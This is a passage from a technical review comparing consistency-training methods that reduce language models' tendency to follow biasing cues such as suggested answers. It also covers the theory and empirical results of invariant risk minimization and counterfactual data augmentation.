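In their own comparison of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT, Gupta and colleagues trained models on the suggested-answer cue and also tested them on five held-out cues. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning. For BCT and RMCT, the table shows how often a model switches to the cued wrong answer when the prompt is wrapped, as a percentage of the questions it answers correctly on the clean prompt.

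| Cue | Gemma 2 2B before | BCT | RMCT | Llama 3.1 8B before | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 49.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 55.5 | 35.0 | 4.2 |
| Planted answer | 79.4 | 39.1 | 36.9 | 75.1 | 58.0 | 25.6 |
| Irrelevant fact | 25.5 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong solved examples | 50.4 | 51.3 | 32.6 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 25.3 |
| Wrong argument | 73.7 | 82.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 74.3 | 21.3 |
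| Black squares | 44.0 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| Average of the five held-out cues | 54.6 | 42.1 | 28.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 18.8 |

ACT and AttCT had smaller effects than RMCT on the held-out cues. They lowered the average to about 48% on Gemma and to 33% and 35% on Llama.

BCT left Llama's held-out average unchanged because opposite effects cancelled out. The model became less likely to follow planted answers and irrelevant facts, but much more likely to follow wrong arguments.

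The ranking of cues by how well BCT transfers to them also differs between the experiments. Wrong solved examples showed the best transfer in Chua and colleagues' experiment, but here BCT had no clear effect on them in either model. Transfer to wrong arguments was weak in that experiment and worse here. This result also counts against the explanation that models copy flawed reasoning, at least in its literal form, because these models wrote no reasoning. RMCT trained on the same cue as BCT and reduced the influence of arguments on both models, so the problem isn't simply that arguments are too different from guesses.

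RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly an artefact of the trained model's preference for answering D. After training, the model answered D to 54% of clean questions, and a model that strongly prefers D will resist most cues that name A, B or C, whatever it has learned about cues. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted the original model's answers to have roughly the same preference, RMCT's advantage over BCT on held-out cues nearly disappeared on Gemma but remained large on Llama.

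One possible explanation for transfer between such different cues is that a model processes them in the same place. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced four types of cue to largely the same few attention heads in most of the models they tested.

### Fine-tuning can also make things worse

In Chua and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on clean prompts made the model slightly less biased. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite on held-out cues, where their self-training control raised average bias from 54.6% to 57.4% on Gemma and from 42.1% to 54.5% on Llama. Some of the ordinary instructions in the training mix had responses from other models, which may have contributed to the increase. In a separate test, briefly fine-tuning both original models on instruction data alone also made them more likely to follow cues.

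The BCT result on Llama therefore depends on the baseline. On held-out cues, BCT did not improve on the original model, but it lowered the average by about 12 points compared with the control, close to the 11 points that Chua and colleagues found on GPT-3.5. The comparison with the original model is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to run BCT on a finished model, because it includes the side effects of fine-tuning. The comparison with the control is more relevant for someone who will fine-tune the model anyway and could add wrapped prompts to the data.

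### The same cue in a different place

Held-out cues often differ from the trained one in where they stand in the prompt as well as in what they say. Gupta and colleagues separated the two by moving suggested answers to four positions. All the training cues had come before the question. For Llama trained with ACT, the reduction in cue following was:

- 93% with the cue before the question
- 70% just before the options
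- 10% just after the options
- 7% at the very end of the prompt

New wordings of the cue made almost no difference compared with new positions. When the cue came before the question, ACT reduced the influence of unfamiliar wordings by 93% and of familiar ones by 92%. Position mattered least for RMCT on Llama, but even there the reduction fell from 97% with the cue at the front to 62% with it at the end.

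Changing a cue's position, which looks trivial to a person, can therefore matter more than changing its wording. Varying the position during training is also an easy way to improve transfer. When Gupta and colleagues spread the BCT training cues over all four positions, still using only suggested answers, the average for the held-out cues fell to 29.2% on Gemma and 34.5% on Llama, from 42.1% on both with ordinary BCT. On Llama, however, the effect was weaker at the front of the prompt, where the reduction dropped from 72% to 38%. Chua and colleagues had also varied the position, which may partly explain why their single-cue training transferred as well as it did.

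### New questions are not new cues

Researchers use "held-out" to mean either new questions or new cues, which can make transfer look much stronger than it is. Gautam and colleagues report a nearly perfect held-out BRR ratio of 0.019 for AttCT, averaged over five models. Gupta and colleagues point out that the evaluation code uses new questions with the same cue wordings as the training data. The sycophancy test by Irpan and colleagues likewise added a familiar kind of suggestion to new questions. Such tests show that a model hasn't just memorised its training questions, but they provide no evidence about cues it wasn't trained to ignore.

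AttCT's measured benefit on Llama shrank as the test cues became less like the training cues. When Gupta and colleagues reran it with the original data, the BRR on new questions fell from 18.3% to 0.5%, a reduction of 97%. When they trained on their own data, which contained suggested answers but not the test's exact wordings, the BRR on the same test fell to 6.2%, a reduction of 66%. On their five held-out cue types, AttCT reduced cue following by only 17%. The comparison is rough, because the training sets differ in other ways and the last figure uses a different measure. Even so, a developer who saw only the 97% figure would badly overestimate the protection against a new cue.

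### A cue that is right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one type of cue and tested it on others. Unlike consistency training, their method uses reinforcement learning and needs correct labels. The training cue is a claim about what most people choose, such as "90% of people choose B", and it points to the correct answer in half of the examples. The model earns a reward for correct answers, a bonus for being right when the cue is wrong, and a penalty for following a wrong cue.

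They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested it on two-option questions from new subjects. With wrong cues, the share of questions on which its answer stayed the same after the cue was added changed as follows:

| Cue | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (trained) | 63.6 | 80.0 |
| Irrelevant information | 40.6 | 79.7 |
| Appeal to authority | 68.5 | 72.9 |

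The training helped most with irrelevant information, a cue the model had never seen. An appeal to authority seems more similar to an appeal to the majority, yet the gain for authority was only about 4 points. Position may again partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues note that the majority claims and the irrelevant information both came after the options, while the appeals to authority appeared within the text. But position can't fully explain it, because on Llama 3.2 3B the gain was larger for authority (27 points) than for irrelevant information (20 points).

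Making the cue right half the time mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on wrong cues, it resisted wrong majority claims slightly better, at 84.2%. But it also began to change its answer when the majority was right, and the share of answers that stayed the same fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The same habit hurt its performance on appeals to authority. So the shortcut that always-wrong cues encourage can also transfer to new cues.

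This method didn't remove answer-order bias either. After training, Qwen3-4B was right 90.4% of the time when the correct option came first but only 40.9% when it came second, down from 47.7% before training. This fits Chua and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to discount added text, since reordering the options adds none, but neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

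## What does invariant risk minimization guarantee about conditions it has not seen?

The experiments on held-out cues don't give a rule for predicting which unknown cues a model will learn to ignore. A mathematical theory addresses a related question for much simpler models: if a model relies only on relations that were the same in every training environment, when will those relations also hold in a new one? Much of this theory concerns invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM's guarantees are strong in a few simple settings, but they require the training environments to have differed in all the ways that matter.

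### The objective

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation, Φ, turns the input into features, and a classifier, w, turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues choose both by solving

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments e,
subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

The first line is ordinary training, where R_e is again the average error in environment e. The second line is the invariance condition, which requires the same classifier w to be the best choice for the given features in every environment. A "green background" feature fails this test. A classifier fitted where 90% of cows stand in green pastures would give the background more weight than one fitted where 80% do, so no single classifier is best in both environments, and Φ has to drop the feature.

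Solving this exactly would mean refitting the classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

minimise Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is only a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The slope measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if every prediction were scaled slightly up or down. When the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any of them. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and at λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

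### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X₁, which is its cause, and X₂, which is its effect. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best weights for a linear prediction depend on which variables it uses:

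| Variables used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 1/11 on X₁, 10/11 on X₂ | 1/21 on X₁, 20/21 on X₂ |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. ERM uses both variables anyway, because X₂ is a near copy of Y. In the first environment, using both gives an average squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. But if someone set X₂ to a million in a new environment, the prediction from both variables would be off by more than 900,000, while the prediction from X₁ alone would be as accurate as before.

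The same example shows what the IRMv1 penalty does. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂. Its predictions are slightly too extreme in the first environment and slightly too cautious in the second. If the error is half the squared difference, its slope as the predictions are scaled up is +0.29 in the first environment and −0.29 in the second. These slopes cancel out in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this weight. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they don't cancel. Only two linear rules have no penalty in either environment. One uses only X₁, with a weight of 1, and the other always predicts 0, which the error term rules out.

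Training for the lowest error in the worst training environment would not find the causal rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is equivalent to weighting the environments differently, and any such weighting here gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21. IRM uses two environments that differ only in noise level to find a rule that works for every value of σ² and every change to X₂.

### Coloured digits

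To test the method with neural networks, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for 25% of the images, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

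| Model | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRMv1 came within about 6 points of a model with no access to colour, even though its training did not identify colour as the spurious cue. However, the comparison favoured IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings based on its performance in the test environment, but did not do so for ERM.

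### Counting environments

Colour is a single spurious feature, and real data usually has many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out what happens then. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and it comes with two groups of features:

z_c = y·μ_c + noise with variance σ_c² (invariant features)
z_e = y·μ_e + noise with variance σ_e² (spurious features)

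The averages and variances of the spurious features z_e depend on the environment, unlike those of the invariant features z_c. The learner sees only the input x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the two groups without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not from a shortage of examples.

When f and the representation are linear, whether IRM succeeds depends on the number of training environments, E, and the number of spurious dimensions, d_e. If E is greater than d_e, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases. If E is d_e or less, and the averages of the spurious features in the different environments are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM objective relies on spurious features.

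A made-up version of the cow example shows why. Suppose each picture has a grass score and a sky score. The table gives the average scores of cow pictures in three countries. The averages for camel pictures are the negatives of these, and each score varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

| Country | Grass | Sky | Grass + sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
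| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With data from only countries A and B, IRM can't use the grass score or the sky score separately, because each predicts "cow" more strongly in one country than in the other. But it can use their sum, which is equally predictive in both countries and so passes the invariance test. When data from country C is added, the sum fails the test, and so does every other combination of the two scores.

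In general, a combination of spurious features with weights p passes the invariance test if p·μ_e = k·σ_e² in every environment, for some constant k. This gives one equation per environment and one unknown weight per spurious dimension. A solution exists if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions and the averages μ_e are linearly independent.

Such a combination can also predict better than the invariant features. Suppose the animal's shape has an average score of 1.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only shape is right about 93% of the time. One that uses only grass + sky is right 98% of the time in both A and B, and one that uses all three scores is right 99.5% of the time. IRM picks the classifier that uses all three because it satisfies the invariance condition and has the lowest error. In a country where cow pictures average −2 for grass and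 −1 for sky, this classifier's accuracy would fall to 19%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the invariance condition and beat the best invariant predictor in every training environment where the spurious combination is informative enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for linear models, but it can require even more environments than the one from Rosenfeld and colleagues. For an input with 100 dimensions, 10 of them invariant, Arjovsky's theorem requires about 100 environments and Rosenfeld's requires 91. Few datasets come from that many distinct conditions.

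### Only the directions that varied

The number of environments matters because more environments can vary in more directions. From country A to country B, the grass score falls by 1 and the sky score rises by 1. IRM's classifier is insensitive to changes of this kind, even large ones. It would work well in a country with averages of 4 for grass and −1 for sky, far outside its training data, because the sum is still 3. It fails when both scores fall together, because A and B do not differ in that way.

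*Anchor regression*, a method for linear models from Rothenhäusler and colleagues (2021), makes this limit explicit. It divides the prediction error into a part that can be predicted from the environment and a part that can't, and minimises

(squared error not explained by the environment) + γ · (squared error explained by the environment).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least-squares regression. A larger γ gives more weight to errors that differ systematically between environments. This somewhat increases error on the training data, but it minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in the data, in the directions in which the training environments differed. Setting γ to 4 therefore protects against shifts up to twice as large in those directions, but no value of γ protects against shifts in a direction that never varied.

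Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* for another linear model, in which the environments differ in how strongly each spurious feature follows the label. Their guarantee holds, outside degenerate cases, if the differences between environments span every spurious direction. Since E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, the guarantee requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. If the spurious features follow the label equally strongly in every environment, no amount of data can separate them from the invariant ones.

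The size of the differences matters too. In the same model, halving the differences means the learner needs about four times as much data. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the learner identified 20% of the invariant features when the separation between environments was 0.1, and 100% when it was 0.6. In another, ten times as much data raised the share identified from 70% to 100%. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports that IRM had a test accuracy of 66.8% on Colored MNIST with the usual training environments, where the colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of images. With environments at 20% and 80%, it reached 72.2%.

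### Can two environments be enough?

Kamath and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result under different assumptions. They assume that inputs and labels can take only finitely many values, and that all their probabilities are analytic functions of a parameter that describes the environment, such as how often the colour disagrees with the label. An analytic function is so smooth that its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. Under these assumptions, for almost any two environments, a representation that passes the full IRM test in both also passes it in every other environment in the family.

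Finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, so two environments picked at random will almost certainly expose every grouping that isn't truly invariant. In the cow example, by contrast, there are infinitely many weighted sums of grass and sky, so one always happens to fit both countries.

The smoothness assumption is also essential. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously but not analytically. Even infinitely many training environments from this family are not enough, because the pattern changes outside the range they cover. For language models, the assumption would mean that new conditions vary according to the same smooth law as the old ones, which may not hold for a new form of manipulation.

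This result applies to the full IRM objective, and the corresponding proof for IRMv1's weaker test needs a continuous range of environments. The result also assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, but in a finite sample, chance differences between environments can leave no feature exactly invariant. When Kamath and colleagues slightly perturbed three environments to imitate sampling error, the only predictor that satisfied IRMv1's condition exactly was the one that always outputs 0.

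Zhou and colleagues also allow for fewer environments if the spurious features vary in only a few dimensions or have some other known structure. But they show that, if a certain search problem is computationally hard, there are cases with only two environments where an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a reasonable amount of data and no efficient algorithm would. This is a worst-case result, and they list several kinds of structure that make the problem tractable.

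### Invariant near the training data only

In the linear case, each new environment rules out some of the remaining solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails when the representation can be non-linear, as in a neural network. They construct a predictor that behaves in two different ways:

1. Around the average spurious features of each training environment, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data.
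2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, just as ERM would.

The IRM penalty depends only on the training data, and almost none of that data is outside the balls. For example, with 1,000 spurious dimensions and balls of radius about 39 standard deviations, fewer than one training example in ten trillion would be outside. The penalty is therefore close to zero. The predictor may even have lower error than a truly invariant one on the few examples outside the balls. No realistic amount of training data would be enough to distinguish the two predictors.

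Nearly all of a new environment's data can fall outside the balls even if the environment is not very unusual, and there the predictor is identical to ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not improve on ERM in this setting. IRM could succeed if the training environments covered the whole range of possible conditions, but then ERM should do about as well.

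The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective doesn't rule it out, but not that training a network would lead to it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise which environment an input came from. The result removes the guarantee for non-linear models without establishing how often they fail.

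### A gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 can also fail on a problem that the full IRM objective solves. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, X₁ for the digit's shape and X₂ for its colour, with a label Y that is +1 or −1. X₁ differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error of each predictor.

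| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% of the time | Colour wrong 25% of the time | Colour wrong 90% of the time (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, with λ very large | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM ignores the colour. IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment, and it relies more on colour as λ increases.

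This happens because IRMv1 only tests whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would improve them. Its solution outputs 0.29 when the shape bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, but the average label in these cases is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second. The output is therefore too low in both, by different amounts. When both bits are +1, it outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high in both environments. These errors balance out, so no overall rescaling would improve the predictions and the penalty is zero. The full IRM condition excludes this solution because it also allows the classifier to correct each output separately.

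More environments don't solve this problem. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 chooses the same predictor however many training environments are added, provided the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. In this example, the harm is limited to the model's confidence, since the sign of the prediction always follows the shape bit and is right 90% of the time. In a version with neural networks and coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM rather than worse.

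### How IRM has done in practice

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether IRM and similar methods improve on carefully tuned ERM. Its benchmark, DomainBed, consists of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects, or wildlife cameras at different sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks using nine algorithms, always keeping one environment for testing. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point.

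On Colored MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the three possible choices of test environment. When they instead used data from the test environment to choose the settings, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM can evidently find a good solution here, but the training environments can't be used to identify the right settings, because models that use the colour do better there. Someone preparing for an unknown condition has no test data to choose settings with.

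ERM has remained hard to beat. *ERM++* (Teterwak and colleagues, 2023) reports that better tuning alone improved on earlier ERM results by more than 5% on a standard set of five datasets, and outperformed the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM with eight newer methods, not including IRM, using 7,402 networks trained on combinations of video, audio, text and sensor data. It describes the overall gains over ERM as marginal. The best method beat ERM by about 1 point on sentiment analysis but by 8 points on detecting faults in motors, and the ranking of methods changed from task to task.

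IRM looks much better in a test on text by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They inserted or selected for shortcuts in three sets of documents, such as a word that usually goes with one label. In a typical set-up, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, and never in the test data. IRM beat ERM by 7 to 58 points in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. When the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, IRM had no difference between them to identify it by, and behaved like ERM.

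They also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the association for the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. In these experiments, they froze the language model that turned the text into features and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. This is close to the setting where the theory is most favourable, and the results don't show what would happen if training changed the whole model.

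These results probably differ from DomainBed's largely because of how the environments were made. Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength varied. They describe the same contrast in earlier work on language inference, where IRM gained little when natural genres of text served as environments but did better when researchers constructed environments around a known bias. IRM was originally appealing because nobody would have to name the spurious feature, but its clearest successes have come when researchers had already identified it.

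### From environments to cues

Consistency training can be described in similar terms, but only by analogy, because the theorems cover predictors trained on labelled data with a simple structure, not language models.

Suppose, unrealistically, that a model's output were a weighted sum of its input features, v·x, and that a cue added a fixed vector c to the input. Giving the same output for the clean prompt x and the wrapped prompt x + c requires

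v·(x + c) = v·x, and therefore v·c = 0.

A single pair of prompts thus removes the effect of the cue, regardless of any other spurious features. In the cow example, two copies of a picture that differ only in the grass would be enough to force the weight on grass to zero. IRM could not guarantee this without data from a third country. Knowing the cue helps because the pair isolates the cue's direction, while IRM has to infer it from how correlations change between environments.

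But the pair of pictures does not restrict the weight given to the sky. Similarly, wrapped prompts that contain a user's guess do not constrain a cue in an independent direction. Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, in contrast to methods such as data augmentation, which enforce known ones. Consistency training also enforces known invariances. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that augmentation should help in new environments if the practitioner is lucky enough to choose edits that cancel the correlations that vary.

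The analogy also suggests why some kinds of variety in training cues help more than others. Many paraphrases of "I think the answer is B" are like environments that hardly differ, whereas moving the sentence to another part of the prompt may add a new direction. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that ACT transferred almost perfectly to new wordings on Llama but poorly to new positions, although their experiment didn't test this explanation.

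In this simple picture, training on one cue changes the effect of another only if their directions overlap. The transfer from users' guesses to black squares and planted answers would then mean that the model represents these cues in partly similar ways, which can't be derived from the theory. Since language models are not linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction with the balls also suggests that a model could give consistent answers on every prompt that resembles its training pairs and still follow cues as before on other prompts, without this showing in the training loss.

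## What does training on edited examples cover, and what does it leave out?

In a linear model, a pair of inputs that differ in one feature fixes the weight on that feature and leaves the other weights free. Real classifiers are more complicated. Researchers have tested how far training on edited examples carries over to changes outside the training set, mostly using text and image classifiers that are older and much smaller than today's language models. The training often produced large gains on the kind of change it used, but its effects on other changes ranged from substantial gains to harm.

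### Two kinds of edit

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) includes a film review with the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and a rating of 3 stars out of 10. An editor reversed the review's sentiment by changing "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8, so the label changed from negative to positive. This edit changed the cause of the label, the words that made the review negative. An edit to a spurious feature might change "sports movie" to "horror movie" and keep the negative label.

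Counterfactual data augmentation can use either kind of edit. A classifier trained on the sports and horror versions with the same label learns that this swap doesn't affect the label, but someone has to think of genre as a possible spurious cue before making the edits.

When the edit reverses the label, the classifier sees nearly the same review twice with opposite labels. The word "sports" and every other word the editor left alone appear in both versions, so none of them helps tell the two apart. Nobody has to list the spurious features, but the editors have to change everything that really bears on the label, because the classifier will learn to ignore whatever they leave alone.

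Consistency training edits spurious features by adding a cue to the prompt and keeping the target response the same. The experiments with reversed labels use a list of genuine features instead of a list of spurious ones, but they are still informative because that list can also be incomplete.

### Reviews rewritten by hand

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. The researchers read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%. The remaining pairs included 1,707 for training and 488 for testing.

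They then trained several classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of two: a linear classifier that looks only at which words occur, and BERT, an early language model from Google.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews (%) | Linear, revised reviews (%) | BERT, original reviews (%) | BERT, revised reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
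| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

A linear classifier trained only on original reviews does little better than chance on revised ones. One reason is that it learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. A revised positive review is a negative review with a few words changed, so "horror" tends to appear in positive reviews in the revised set. Training on both sets removes the association but lowers accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points. Adding more original reviews instead helps much less, since even 19,000 of them raise accuracy on revised reviews only to 60.9%. BERT depended much less on such words, even when trained only on original reviews.

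The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the training ones, so these gains are for a kind of change that the classifier had trained on. The edits also helped with text from new sources, at least in these tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of classifier on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. Training on the mixed set gave better results than training on the same number of original reviews in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

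### A less successful case

The results were worse for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. This task has many shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 hypotheses from SNLI, a standard dataset, without the premises, and it got 69% of the test examples right. Always picking the most common label would get about 35%.

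Workers edited the premise or the hypothesis to change the label to each of the other two, which gave about 8,300 examples including the originals. BERT trained on this set was 64.6% accurate on examples with edited premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On ordinary test examples, its accuracy was about 4 points lower after training on the edited set than after training on the ordinary one.

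Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the edits also help on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with premises from ten different sources. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets:

- the 8,300 original and edited examples
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples
- the 1,700 originals without the edits

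Training with the edited examples worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples. In one challenge test, every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", which leaves its meaning unchanged but adds a negation. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training with the edits than after training on either of the other sets.

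One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the original text. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the augmented set and 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. They point out that if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data.

The task may also matter. A review's sentiment depends mostly on expressions of opinion, so an editor has to change those to reverse the sentiment. In natural language inference, changing almost any word in the hypothesis could make it false, so an editor needs to change only one.

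### What the editors left alone

Joshi and He (2021) give an example of what edited data can leave out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also work, but if the training data contains only the first edit, "two" appears equally often with both labels. The word then doesn't help a classifier predict the label in training, so the classifier may fail when the label depends on the number.

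Their linear argument formalizes this using the same kind of data as Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis of IRM. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, genuine features x_r with mean y·μ_r, and spurious features x_s with mean y·μ_s. The noise around these means has variance 1. In ordinary training data from a single environment, both groups of features predict the label in the same way, so a linear classifier gives weight to both.

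Now add an edited copy of each example. The edit reverses the label and shifts the genuine features by −2y·μ_r, which moves them to the typical values for the opposite label. The spurious features stay where they were. The average of label times spurious features is therefore μ_s in the original examples and −μ_s in the edited ones, so across the whole set it is

(μ_s − μ_s)/2 = 0.

The spurious features no longer predict the label. The best linear classifier gives them no weight, although nobody had to say what they were.

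But suppose the editors change only some of the genuine features, x_r1, and leave the rest, x_r2, alone. The same calculation applies to x_r2:

(μ_r2 − μ_r2)/2 = 0.

The classifier then ignores x_r2 as well. In the training data, nothing distinguishes a genuine feature that nobody edited from a spurious one.

Whether the edits are worthwhile depends on how much of the genuine signal they cover. Let a be the edited share, ‖μ_r1‖²/‖μ_r‖², and suppose the genuine and spurious features are equally informative in training, with ‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1. Joshi and He measure a classifier's error as the average squared difference between its output and that of an ideal classifier, one that uses all the genuine features and no spurious ones. The test data has spurious features that are unrelated to the label. Without any edits, the error is 1/6, or about 0.17. With edits, it is

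1/2 − a/(1 + a).

This is 0.27 when the edits cover 30% of the signal and 0.06 when they cover 80%. The edits do more harm than good if they cover less than half. (Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, but their proof leaves out a term for the correlation between the edited and unedited features. Including it gives 50%.)

### Transfer between types of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline was a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples.

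| Test edits | Ordinary examples (%) | Trained on word swaps (%) | Trained on insertions (%) | Trained on phrase replacements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Numbers | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

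Training on word swaps improved accuracy on word swaps but lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Training on phrase replacements transferred best to other types, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

Some of this harm depends on which examples were in the sample. When Joshi and He averaged over five samples, training on word swaps beat the baseline on all six types of edit. Training on insertions still did badly on negation, scoring 57.8% against the baseline's 66.8%. When edited examples made up a tenth of a training set of about 7,000, training on any one type of edit scored at most 1.5 points below the baseline on every test.

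Transfer was also better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training that included word swaps raised accuracy on edited numbers from 61.0% to 70.8% and on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%, almost as much as it did on word swaps. Training on negation raised accuracy on insertions but slightly lowered it on word swaps and phrase replacements. The risk described in the linear argument is therefore real, but in practice classifiers often learn more than the edited feature.

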